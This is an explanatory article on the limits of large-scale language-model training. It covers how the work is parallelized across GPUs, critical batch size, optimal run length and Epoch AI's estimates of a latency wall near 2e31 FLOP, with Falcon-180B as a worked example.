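# Latency and data-movement limits on the largest feasible training run

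## How one training run is divided among many chips

Training a large language model takes more arithmetic than any single processor could finish in a human lifetime, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which must exchange results during training. Adding chips reduces each chip's arithmetic faster than its communication, and some steps must be done one after another, which limits how much time extra chips can save. How large a model could a developer train in three months with an unlimited supply of chips, and what would prevent it from training a larger one?

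The three months stand in for a commercial limit. Training runs rarely last longer than six months, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) by the research group Epoch AI, because hardware and software keep improving and no laboratory wants to release an outdated model. Growth in training compute has therefore come mainly from larger clusters. The original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, was trained on 8 GPUs in 12 hours. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 16,000 GPUs in about two months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024.

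### The arithmetic of a run

A language model predicts what comes next in a text using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In a transformer, the parameters are arranged in matrices within a stack of layers. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by its matrices and passes a new list, the token's activations, to the next layer. This computation through the whole stack is the forward pass. The training program then compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and scores the error. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. The result, one number per parameter, is the gradient.

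A gradient computed from one sentence is noisy, so the program averages gradients over a batch, often of several million tokens, before updating the weights. Each update is called a gradient step, and the next batch uses the new weights. In synchronous training, the standard method, all chips combine their results before each update.

The cost of all this follows a simple rule. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, and count in FLOP, single floating-point additions or multiplications. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because every matrix multiplication on the way forward calls for two on the way back: one gives the gradient of the weights, the other the gradient of the activations, which the preceding layer needs before it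 can do its own part. The total is

C ≈ 6ND

an estimate that goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. It leaves out the work of relating the tokens of a passage to one another, which is small unless the passages are very long compared with the width of the model.

A developer with a fixed C can buy a larger model or more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters to find the best split, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. (Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into the model.) Their estimates work out at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model of one trillion parameters, for instance, would want 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the field usually writes as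 1.27e26. As a test they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and the smaller model did better across a wide range of tasks. Putting this Chinchilla rule, D = 20N, into the compute rule gives

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. Doubling the model quadruples the compute, and a ceiling on compute is also a ceiling on model size.

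The rule has held up reasonably well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the nearly constant ratio to the empirical finding that error falls at about the same rate with extra parameters as with extra data. But developers often depart from the rule on purpose, because a small model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter costs less to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times what the rule prescribes. For a given amount of compute, that choice means a smaller model and more tokens to process. Applying the rule to the ceilings on training also requires extrapolation, because those ceilings concern models hundreds of times larger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. They saw signs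 in their own data that the rule may overstate the best model size at high compute.

### Four ways to split the work

Falcon-180B is a good worked example because its developers at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published the layout of the run. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes a dense model with 180 billion parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. That is 19 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio. The compute rule gives 3.8e24 FLOP, which matches the paper's figure. The run used up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 GPUs in Amazon's cloud.

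Memory alone would have required many GPUs. Training had to store the weights, the gradient and the update rule's running averages, which took 20 bytes per parameter, or 3,600 gigabytes in total. Each GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory.

Data parallelism splits the batch among several complete copies of the model. Each copy computes a gradient from its own share of the tokens, and every copy needs the sum of these gradients before the weights change. Once per gradient step, the chips compute this sum through an exchange called an all-reduce, which leaves every participating chip with the total. In an efficient version, each chip first collects and adds up one slice of the numbers, then sends its finished slice to the rest. Each chip receives about two numbers for every number in the gradient, however many chips take part. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* (2025), a chapter of Google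 DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, points out that the exchange for one layer can run in the background while the backward pass continues through the others.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into consecutive stages, each held by a different group of chips. Activations pass forward from stage to stage, and gradients pass back. Pipeline parallelism requires communication only at the boundaries between stages, so it generates little traffic. If the whole batch moved through as one block, only one stage would work at a time, so engineers split the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. With P stages and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for a fraction (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time, called the pipeline bubble. With eight stages, the bubble is 88 percent for a single block and 18 percent for 32 microbatches.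 Cleverer schedules can remove nearly all of it but use more memory.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer. Each chip multiplies by its own piece and gets a partial answer, and the chips must add up their partial answers, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before the next layer can begin. Splitting the first matrix of a pair by columns and the second by rows saves one exchange, because a single all-reduce then serves both. Every layer still needs these exchanges on both the forward and backward passes, and the arithmetic that depends on them has to wait, so engineers normally keep tensor parallelism within one server, or node, where up to eight GPUs share very fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink.

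Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one token, according to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). The N in the compute rule is then the smaller number. When the experts are on different chips, each such layer needs two exchanges, one to send every token's activations to the chips that hold its experts and one to bring the results back. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) says this traffic can come to dominate the running time as clusters grow. Nvidia's engineers estimate that, without optimization, it can take up to 60 percent of training time for a model like DeepSeek-V3.

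Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, the technical paper behind Epoch AI's article, argue that there are only four independent ways to divide a training run among chips. A single matrix multiplication can be split only along the batch (data parallelism) or along the sides of the weight matrix (tensor parallelism). Any further division has to put different matrices on different chips, and those matrices belong either to different layers (pipeline parallelism) or to different experts (expert parallelism). Splitting a long passage of text across chips, a common technique, counts on this view as data parallelism with some extra communication.

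### The Falcon layout

Falcon-180B is dense, so its developers combined three methods. They divided its 80 layers into 8 pipeline stages of 10 layers each, and split the matrices in each stage across the 8 GPUs of one node. One copy of the model took 64 GPUs, and they ran 64 copies side by side, for a total of 4,096 GPUs. A full batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, and each copy processed 32 of the sequences.

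Formulas from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show how unequal the resulting traffic is. Here b is the batch size in tokens, L is the number of layers, and d is the width of the activations (14,848 for Falcon). The last two columns assume two bytes per number and a link of 50 gigabits per second, the speed of Falcon's connections between nodes.

| Method | Degree | Numbers moved per step, whole cluster | Received per GPU | Time over a 50 Gbit/s link |
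|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 8 | 4Lbd × (8 − 1) ≈ 1.4e14 | 68 GB | 11 s |
| Data | 64 | 2N × (64 − 1) ≈ 2.3e13 | 11 GB | 1.8 s |
| Pipeline | 8 | 2bd × (8 − 1) ≈ 8.7e11 | 0.4 GB | 0.07 s |

The arithmetic of one step would occupy all 4,096 GPUs for about 3.5 seconds at peak speed, and longer in practice. The gradient exchange takes less time than that and can overlap with the arithmetic. The tensor traffic would take too long to overlap if it ran between nodes, so it stays on the links inside each node. The formulas also show why developers mix methods. Traffic for data and pipeline parallelism grows linearly with the degree of each, while the size of the cluster is the product of all the degrees. Raising several degrees together therefore moves less data than raising one very far.

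### Latency and bandwidth

The table counts only volume. A message also takes some minimum time to arrive however little it contains, and this delay is its latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. Roughly,

time = latency + size / bandwidth

On a link that carries 50 gigabits (6.25 gigabytes) per second, the data in a one-gigabyte message takes 0.16 seconds to send. A latency of one microsecond, about the figure Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give for InfiniBand, a network common in such clusters, adds a negligible amount to that. The data in a one-kilobyte message takes only 0.16 microseconds, so latency accounts for most of the total of 1.16 microseconds. Doubling the bandwidth halves the time for the large message but reduces the time for the small one only to 1.08 microseconds.

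Both effects appeared in the Falcon run. Almazrouei and colleagues found that their modest bandwidth had only a limited effect on overall speed, mostly through the all-reduce between copies. The main bottleneck for pipeline communication, which carries the least data, was the latency of Amazon's network, especially when they trained smaller models. Spreading a fixed model over more chips makes latency a bigger problem, because the pieces of work and many of the messages get smaller while the delay stays the same. A developer can get more bandwidth by adding chips and cables, but adding chips does not reduce latency.

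### What cannot be split

The general form of the problem goes back to Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n processors, the speed-up over a single processor is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

which approaches 1/s as n grows. This is Amdahl's law. With 1 percent of the job in sequence, 1,000 processors give a speed-up of 91, 10,000 give 99, and no number can reach 100. The standard reply is that people with more processors take on bigger jobs, and that in much scientific computing the sequential part hardly grows with the job. Whether that reply works for training depends on what happens to the sequential part as models get larger.

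Training has two chains of computations that must run in order. Within a step, each layer needs the output of the one before it, and the backward pass runs through the same layers in reverse. Across the run, each gradient step needs the weights that the previous step produced. Pipeline parallelism keeps the chips busy with other microbatches, but each token still passes through every layer in turn. Falcon-180B has 80 layers and trained for roughly 830,000 steps, so with two passes per step it needed about 130 million layer computations in strict order. A delay of 10 microseconds at each, typical for a small all-reduce inside a node, would add about 22 minutes, which is negligible in a run of weeks.

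But larger models usually have more layers, and under the Chinchilla rule they need more training tokens. More tokens require more steps unless the batch size grows in proportion, and increasing it beyond the critical batch size saves few further steps. The chain therefore gets longer, but the run must still finish within three months.

Epoch AI derives two limits from this for a three-month run with the chips and methods of 2024. The lower limit, about 2e28 FLOP, is the utilization cliff, beyond which data movement leaves the chips idle much of the time. A developer willing to pay for idle chips could go further, up to the latency wall at about 2e31 FLOP, where the delays along the chain fill the whole three months and adding chips makes no difference. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who round the two figures to 1e28 and 1e31, expect their formula to locate the cliff only to within an order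 of magnitude or two. Falcon-180B used about one five-thousandth of the compute at which Epoch AI places the cliff.

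## Why a run needs many steps in sequence (2018 to early 2024)

As the batch grows, each doubling cuts the number of gradient steps by a smaller fraction, so even a developer with unlimited chips can't train every model in a handful of steps. A batch is a sample of the available text, and its gradient is an estimate of the true gradient, the one that all the text would give. Once the estimate is good, adding more tokens barely changes it.

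### Noise in the gradient

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out roughly where that point lies. Averaging over B independent examples leaves the expected gradient unchanged and divides its variance by B. They then approximated the loss (the model's prediction error) near the current weights by a quadratic curve. A short move along the estimated gradient lowers the loss in proportion to the length of the move. Curvature raises it again in proportion to the square of the length, and noise makes this second effect larger, because random movement adds to the cost and on average gains nothing. A noisier gradient therefore calls for a shorter move. If the developer chooses the best length for each batch size, one step is expected to lower the loss by

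loss reduction = maximum / (1 + noise scale / B)

A gradient without noise would achieve the maximum. The gradient noise scale is measured in examples, or in tokens for a language model. In its simplified form, it is the variance of the gradient from a single example, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the noise and signal in the batch gradient are equally large.

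With a batch size one tenth of the noise scale, a step makes 1/(1 + 10), or 9 percent, of the maximum progress. At the noise scale it makes 50 percent, and at ten times the noise scale 91 percent. The first tenfold increase in batch size therefore multiplies the progress per step by 5.5, and the second by only 1.8.

Adding up the steps of a whole run gives a trade-off between S, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, and E, the number of examples processed on the way:

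(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps that would suffice with a very large batch, and E_min is the amount of data that would suffice with a very small one. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min. Their theory predicts that this ratio roughly equals the noise scale, suitably averaged over the run.

| Batch size | Progress per step | Steps needed | Data and compute needed |
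|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 9% of maximum | 11 × S_min | 1.1 × E_min |
| Critical | 50% of maximum | 2 × S_min | 2 × E_min |
| Ten times critical | 91% of maximum | 1.1 × S_min | 11 × E_min |

Increasing the batch size from the critical value to ten times that value requires 5.5 times as much compute and removes only 45 percent of the steps. Adding more chips cannot reduce the number of steps below the minimum, S_min, which corresponds to the sequential share in Amdahl's law.

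McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions." It finds the best single step, which may not be the best step for the whole run. It also assumes a well-tuned learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) and applies only to the loss on the training data. Experiments were needed to test whether it describes real training.

### The experiments of 2018

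McCandlish and colleagues tested it on eight tasks, from recognizing handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. For nearly all the tasks, they trained at a wide range of batch sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and recorded how many steps and examples it took to reach fixed levels of performance. They fitted the trade-off curve to these points to get the critical batch size. They then compared it with the simplified noise scale, which can be measured during a single run with almost no extra computation, because in data-parallel training the program only has to compare the length of each chip's gradient with the length of the average gradient.

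The curve fitted well in most cases. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude, while critical batch sizes varied far more than that between tasks. For ImageNet photographs, the critical batch size averaged about 15,000 images over a run, and the noise scale was 30,000. For a small language model, the figures were 100,000 and 150,000 tokens. The prediction was too low by a factor of ten for a one-against-one version of Dota and by a factor of twenty for one image model, and the team could not explain why the accuracy varied.

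The critical batch size rises during training. In the language model it started at about 700 tokens, because early on even a rough gradient points the right way. Later the gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so a developer can usefully enlarge the batch partway through a run. Three language models of different widths had about the same noise scale at the same loss. The larger ones ended with a higher noise scale only because they reached a lower loss.

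OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a summary for a general audience, concluded that ever larger batches were likely to become useful because complex tasks tend to have noisier gradients. This would remove one possible limit on the growth of AI systems.

At the same time, Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google Brain were running a much larger set of experiments. For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), they trained 168,160 models across 35 workloads, each a combination of model, dataset and training algorithm. They counted the steps needed to reach a fixed error on data held back from training. They searched separately for the best learning rate and related settings at each batch size, usually with 100 trials. Without these separate searches, the comparison would favor the batch size for which the settings were tuned.

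Every workload produced a curve of the same shape. At first, doubling the batch halved the number of steps. Then the savings shrank and eventually stopped. Depending on the workload, the halving ended at a batch size between 16 and 8,192 examples, and the savings stopped between about 512 and 65,536. Each sentence in the text datasets counted as one example, so these figures cannot be compared directly with batch sizes in tokens.

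Some of the variation came from the training algorithm. Adding momentum, a rule that carries part of earlier updates into the next one, raised the limit of perfect halving from 16 examples to 256 for one small image network. Shallue and colleagues thought that algorithms that also estimate the curvature of the loss might raise it further. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph agree that such methods could greatly raise critical batch sizes, but doubt they will ever be practical for frontier training, because full curvature information is normally intractable to compute and the approximations can be unstable.

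Shallue and colleagues at Google also found no evidence that large batches produce worse models. They traced many earlier reports of this effect to learning rates tuned at only one batch size, or to comparisons that fixed the number of passes over the data and so gave small batches many more steps. Their own protocol also had weaknesses, because they chose the search ranges by hand and reported the best trial at each batch size, which shows what is achievable more than what a developer can expect.

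The two studies are not fully consistent on model size. When Shallue and colleagues trained transformers of several widths to the same target error, the narrower ones could use larger batches. If the loss alone determined the critical batch size, width should have made no difference.

### From loss to compute

Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size for transformer language models in 2020 and sided with the simpler view. In the two model sizes they compared, it depended on the loss and not on the number of parameters:

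critical batch size ≈ 2 × 10⁸ tokens / L^(1/0.21)

L is the loss in nats per token, a logarithmic measure of how badly the model predicts the text. The exponent is about 4.8, so the critical batch size doubles each time the loss falls by 13 percent. The formula gives a critical batch size of 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3 and 7.4 million at a loss of 2. For the largest models the researchers could train, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the best batch size at the end of training was 1 to 2 million tokens.

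They then extrapolated from their data, in which the loss fell as compute to the power −0.05. This makes the critical batch size grow as compute to the power 0.24. Their method of allocating compute increased the training data only slightly faster, as compute to the power 0.27. The number of steps is data divided by batch size, so it would grow as compute to the power 0.03. A billionfold increase in compute would therefore less than double the number of sequential steps in a run.

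This favorable result depended on putting most of the extra compute into larger models, advice that Hoffmann and colleagues overturned in 2022. Under their Chinchilla rule, data grow as the square root of compute. Even if batch size still grew as compute to the power 0.24, steps would grow as compute to the power 0.26, and a billionfold increase in compute would multiply the number of steps by about 220.

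Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did not reuse the 0.24. The 2020 formula uses the whole loss, part of which is irreducible because no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and expected the noise scale to grow without limit as the loss approached its true minimum. But they saw no sign of that minimum in their data, so they wrote a formula in which the loss could fall to zero.

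The later argument uses the reducible loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. Finding a useful direction for the next step requires detecting a difference between the model's predictions and real text. A smaller difference takes more tokens to detect, and the number of tokens needed is inversely proportional to the reducible loss. If the critical batch size depends on nothing else, it should follow the same relationship. For models trained by the Chinchilla rule, the reducible loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/6. The critical batch size should therefore grow as compute to the power 1/6, so a tenfold larger batch would require a millionfold larger run.

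For dense models, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph anchored this rule to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, taking its batch size as 2²² (about 4.2 million) tokens and its compute as about 3e23 FLOP:

batch size = 4.2 million tokens × (C / 3e23)^(1/6)

They present the reasoning as a conjecture, and nobody had tested it at anything near the scale where they applied it. Its weakest part is the assumption that only the reducible loss matters, which the results on narrow transformers had already made somewhat doubtful.

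In *DeepSeek LLM* (January 2024), Bi, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek reported a much steeper trend, with batch size growing as compute to the power 0.3271. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph kept 1/6 as their baseline because many of DeepSeek's models were overtrained, with more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. A trend among such models may not hold for models that follow the rule. Overtraining would not easily avoid these limits either, because a smaller model leaves less to divide by tensor parallelism and the extra tokens require more steps.

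When compute grows a thousandfold under the Chinchilla rule, the number of steps grows tenfold with an exponent of 1/6 but only about threefold with 0.33. *Power Lines* (2025) and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) report later measurements that changed both exponents and linked the critical batch size mainly to the number of training tokens.

### How long a run can last

A long chain of steps is a problem because developers can't wait indefinitely for a run to finish. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2022) examines why. It considers a developer who must finish by a certain date and has to decide when to start. Starting earlier leaves more time for training, but starting later lets the developer buy better chips to use for the whole run.

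Suppose that the compute a dollar buys improves exponentially at a rate g per year. A run of L years that ends on the deadline then gets an amount of compute proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. In a longer run than that, each day of delay gains more from better hardware than it loses in training time.

With hardware progress alone, at the 2022 estimate of g = 0.28, the best run length is 3.6 years. Adding an estimated 0.54 for algorithmic progress shortens it to 1.2 years. Training budgets were also growing quickly, which is another reason to wait, and including that growth raises the total rate to 1.85 and shortens the best length to 6.5 months.

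The optimum is fairly flat. At the rate of 1.85, a one-year run and a three-month run each get 21 percent less effective compute than a 6.5-month run that ends on the same day. The model therefore gives a good reason to avoid runs of several years, but only a weak reason to prefer six months to three.

Its answer also depends on whether a developer can add chips during a run. If so, growing budgets are no longer a reason to wait, because the developer can buy more chips at any time. For this case, with hardware and algorithms both improving, Sevilla and colleagues give a best length of 10.2 months in an analysis added in May 2026. They consider the rate of algorithmic progress the largest uncertainty, because they estimated it from image recognition and it may well be faster for language models. Other pressures favor shorter runs. A developer who rents a small part of a cloud provider's capacity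 does best to wait and then use many chips briefly. Long runs are also hard to keep going. Meta's engineers reported that, while training their OPT language model on 128 servers, they could not go more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair.

Laboratories seldom work toward a fixed date and may be willing to wait for a better model. Sevilla and colleagues argue that the length of a run still matters, because many laboratories start runs at different times. In any given quarter, the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length will release the model trained with the most compute, and those that trained for much longer or shorter will fall behind.

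Epoch AI later updated the estimate with newer trends. Assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, it puts the longest sensible run at 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval from 6.1 to 14.2. It leaves out growing budgets, reasoning that developers can now add chips partway through a run. It also finds that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. At that rate, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would then need to add chips faster to sustain that growth.

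*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses data to challenge this model of how developers reason. A defender of the model replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. The defender still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent speed. Under either account, a run would not last many years. The three months that Epoch AI assumes for its ceilings is a convention within this range, and a developer could plausibly train for three times as long.

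The time available for each step is the length of the run divided by the number of steps. A dense model trained with 2e28 FLOP, the compute at the utilization cliff, would have about 13 trillion parameters and 258 trillion training tokens under the Chinchilla rule. The table starts from GPT-3's batch size and applies each exponent in turn.

| Growth of batch size with compute | Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Time per step, three months | Time per step, nine months |
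|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 million | 62 million | 0.13 s | 0.38 s |
| Power 1/6 | 27 million | 9.7 million | 0.82 s | 2.4 s |
| Power 0.33 | 159 million | 1.6 million | 4.8 s | 15 s |

With the exponent of 1/6 and a three-month run, each step must finish in 0.82 seconds. In that time, the chips have to take a batch forward and backward through every layer of a model about 70 times the size of Falcon-180B and combine their gradients.

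## The limit set by latency (August to November 2024)

With unlimited chips, a developer could cut each chip's share of the arithmetic in a training step almost to nothing. The step would still take some time, because the layers have to run one after another and each multiplication has a delay that doesn't shrink with the amount of work. The minimum step time limits how many steps fit into three months, and so how large a model the developer can train.

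### From steps to a ceiling

Epoch AI sets out the calculation in its article on data movement, following Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with N parameters needs 20N training tokens. If each batch holds B tokens and the developer uses every token once, the run takes

steps = 20N / B

In each step, the batch passes forward through all the layers and then backward. The calculation assumes two matrix multiplications per layer, one after the other. The backward pass has twice as many, but those for the weight gradients don't hold up the preceding layer, which leaves two per layer in sequence in each direction. If "latency" here means the shortest time in which the chips can finish one multiplication and combine their results, then

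time per step ≥ 4 × layers × latency

Multiplying this by the number of steps gives the shortest possible run:

run time ≥ 80 × N × layers × latency / B

Turned around, the same condition limits the size of the model:

N ≤ (run time × B) / (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI's example uses a latency of 9 microseconds (µs), 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a run of three months. Each step then takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 µs, or 4.3 milliseconds. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion steps. Those steps process 7.3 quadrillion tokens, enough for a model of about 365 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Under the rule C ≈ 120N², training a model of that size takes 2e31 FLOP, about five million times the compute of Falcon-180B.

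Two multiplications per layer is a low count. A transformer layer also contains attention, which relates the tokens of a passage to one another, and in the original design attention runs before the two multiplications. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave attention out of the chain because a developer can run it in parallel with those multiplications, as in some models.

### Where the nine microseconds come from

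Half of the figure comes from measurements by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who timed matrix multiplications of many sizes on an A100 using Nvidia's standard software library. For large matrices, the time grew with the cube of the matrix size, as the amount of arithmetic does. For smaller matrices, the time fell more slowly, and it stopped falling at about 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices were. The researchers report that other GPUs behave similarly.

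*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an earlier online post by Erdil, attributes the latency floor to delays inside the chip. The A100's clock ticks about every 0.7 nanoseconds. Access to the L1 cache, the small memory next to the arithmetic units, takes about 30 ticks, and access to the larger L2 cache takes 200 to 350. These delays add up, and the chip also needs time to set up each operation, so even the smallest multiplication takes more than 6,000 ticks.

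Jacob Steinhardt had reached a similar number by calculation. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* uses the A100's rated speeds to calculate how long a matrix multiplication takes when split among as many GPUs as can still work efficiently. The result is one or two microseconds in theory and perhaps four to five in practice. The match with the measured floor is partly a coincidence, because most of Steinhardt's figure is useful work and all of the floor is overhead. The post also argues that the time for a pass depends on how many multiplications come in sequence and hardly at all on the width of the model, because more GPUs can always share a wider matrix, and this applies to training too.

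The other half of the nine microseconds is an allowance for the all-reduce that follows when several chips share a multiplication. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a well-designed network in which this exchange takes a few microseconds regardless of how many chips take part. That is optimistic by 2024 standards, since they give about 10 microseconds as typical for an all-reduce among the eight GPUs of a single node.

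### How the ceiling responds to its inputs

The largest model is proportional to run time and batch size, and inversely proportional to layers and latency. Compute grows as the square of the model, so

ceiling ∝ (run time × B / (layers × latency))²

If the network exchange takes the typical 10 microseconds, adding the 4.5-microsecond floor brings the latency to 14.5 microseconds, about 1.6 times the original figure. The largest model then shrinks from 400 trillion parameters to 400 × 9/14.5, or 248 trillion. The ceiling falls to 120 × (2.48e14)², or 7e30 FLOP, a little over a third of what it was. A nine-month run would raise the ceiling ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress this sensitivity and treat their latency estimates as accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude.

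Faster hardware can't be relied on to raise the limit soon. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of GPU performance since Nvidia released the V100 in 2017. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a tenfold reduction, to 0.9 microseconds, as a generous estimate of the best that anything like present technology could achieve, because that is only a few times longer than a single read from a chip's main memory. Such a reduction would raise the limit a hundredfold.

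Batch size and depth are harder to pin down because neither stays constant as models grow. For depth, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a curve to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained:

layers ≈ 3.67 × (N / 1 million)^0.27

On this trend, a model with ten times the parameters has about 1.9 times the layers. Under the baseline assumption, it can also use batches about 2.2 times as large. The two effects nearly cancel, which is why the simple formula holds layer count and batch size constant.

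The ceiling depends heavily on that cancellation. Write a for the power of compute at which batch size grows, minus the power at which the number of layers grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's general formula then amounts to

ceiling / 3e23 = (2e31 / 3e23)^(1/(1 − 2a))

where 3e23 FLOP is roughly the compute of GPT-3, the reference run from which both quantities start to grow. On the baseline assumptions a is about 0.03, and the wall moves out to 7e31 FLOP, the figure that Epoch AI also gives. If depth followed the trend and batches stayed at 4 million tokens, a would be −0.135 and the wall would stand at about 4e29. If batches grew and depth stayed fixed, it would stand at about 2e35. (The steeper batch trend that DeepSeek reported would take it to about 3e36, even with depth growing.)

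The depth trend fits the models well, but it only describes what Hoffmann and colleagues chose to build. They didn't test whether a shallower model would have performed as well, and Epoch AI calls the trend weak evidence about future models.

### Why more chips cannot help

The formula for the latency wall doesn't include the number of chips, so adding chips doesn't speed up a run that has reached it. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, adding chips still makes the cluster faster, though less efficient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, eight times as many chips would run at half the utilization and finish the work four times as fast. At the latency wall, they would run at one eighth of the utilization and take as long as before.

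No way of dividing a run avoids this limit. Tensor parallelism gives each chip a smaller piece of a multiplication, but each piece already takes the minimum possible time. With pipeline parallelism, the layers still run one after another. Data parallelism could use the extra chips to process a larger batch, but increasing the batch beyond the critical batch size saves few steps.

A training run at the latency wall of 2e31 FLOP would need about 1.3 billion H100s running at their peak 8-bit speed to finish in three months. It would need far more than that because utilization at the wall would be low.

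### The cost of keeping the chips busy

The minimum step time requires the whole batch to move through the model as one block, which leaves most of the chips idle at any moment. For efficient training, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph instead split the batch into microbatches, give each layer its own pipeline stage and use a schedule that leaves no chip idle. It needs about twice as many microbatches as there are layers. For each microbatch, a chip performs two multiplications on the forward pass and four on the backward pass, because the weight gradients now take up its time as well. Each of the six takes at least as long as the latency, which gives

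time per step ≥ 2 × layers × 6 × latency = 12 × layers × latency

This is three times the minimum for a single block. The largest model is therefore a third of the size, and the largest run uses a ninth of the compute. With 100 layers and the other inputs unchanged, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get a latency limit of 3e30 FLOP on efficient training. The absolute limit is nine times higher, or about 2e31 FLOP when both figures are rounded.

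The 3e30 figure may be too high even as an estimate of what latency alone allows. It assumes that a chip can work at full speed on a multiplication that lasts only 9 microseconds. In an earlier post, Erdil wrote that an A100 needs about 100 microseconds to make good use of its arithmetic units. Using 100 microseconds instead of 9 would lower the limit by a factor of about 120, to 2e28. Steinhardt's calculation suggests that much shorter multiplications can still be fairly efficient, so the right value probably depends on how well engineers can write the software.

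### The August estimate

Three months before the November article, Epoch AI published an estimate of the latency wall in a longer report on whether training compute could keep growing through 2030, which also covers power, chip supply and data. The estimate uses the same A100 measurement, but assumes a more conventional layer and the networks developers had at the time.

The August report counts four sequential multiplications per layer. One prepares the inputs to attention, one represents the attention computation, and two follow it. The forward and backward passes together take eight per layer in every step.

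Each multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds on the chip, plus 9.2 for an all-reduce within a node. The 9.2 comes from the published settings of NCCL, Nvidia's software for communication between GPUs, and consists of 6.8 microseconds to start the exchange and 0.6 for each of four hops between GPUs. The total is 13.7 microseconds per multiplication, or about 110 for the eight multiplications in a layer.

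For its main example, the report rounds this up to 120 microseconds per layer. It assumes a nine-month run and batches of 60 million tokens, which people have speculated was the batch size of GPT-4. The text describes the number of layers as roughly the cube root of the number of parameters, but the footnotes use the fitted curve from Hoffmann and colleagues' models, which in this form is layers = 0.088 × N^0.27. Depth now grows with the model, so the condition becomes

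N^1.27 ≤ (run time × B) / (20 × 0.088 × delay per layer)

The largest model has 700 trillion parameters and needs 6e31 FLOP. According to the layer formula, it would have about 900 layers.

Keeping every exchange inside a node of eight GPUs isn't realistic for a model of that size. When tensor parallelism extends over many nodes, the report estimates the time for one multiplication and its all-reduce as

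delay = 7.4 µs + 2 × (n × 0.6 µs + log₂(m) × 5 µs)

Here m is the number of participating nodes and n is the number of participating GPUs in each. The logarithm comes from arranging the nodes as a tree, which gains one level each time the number of nodes doubles. The factor of two comes from sending the partial sums up the tree and the total back down.

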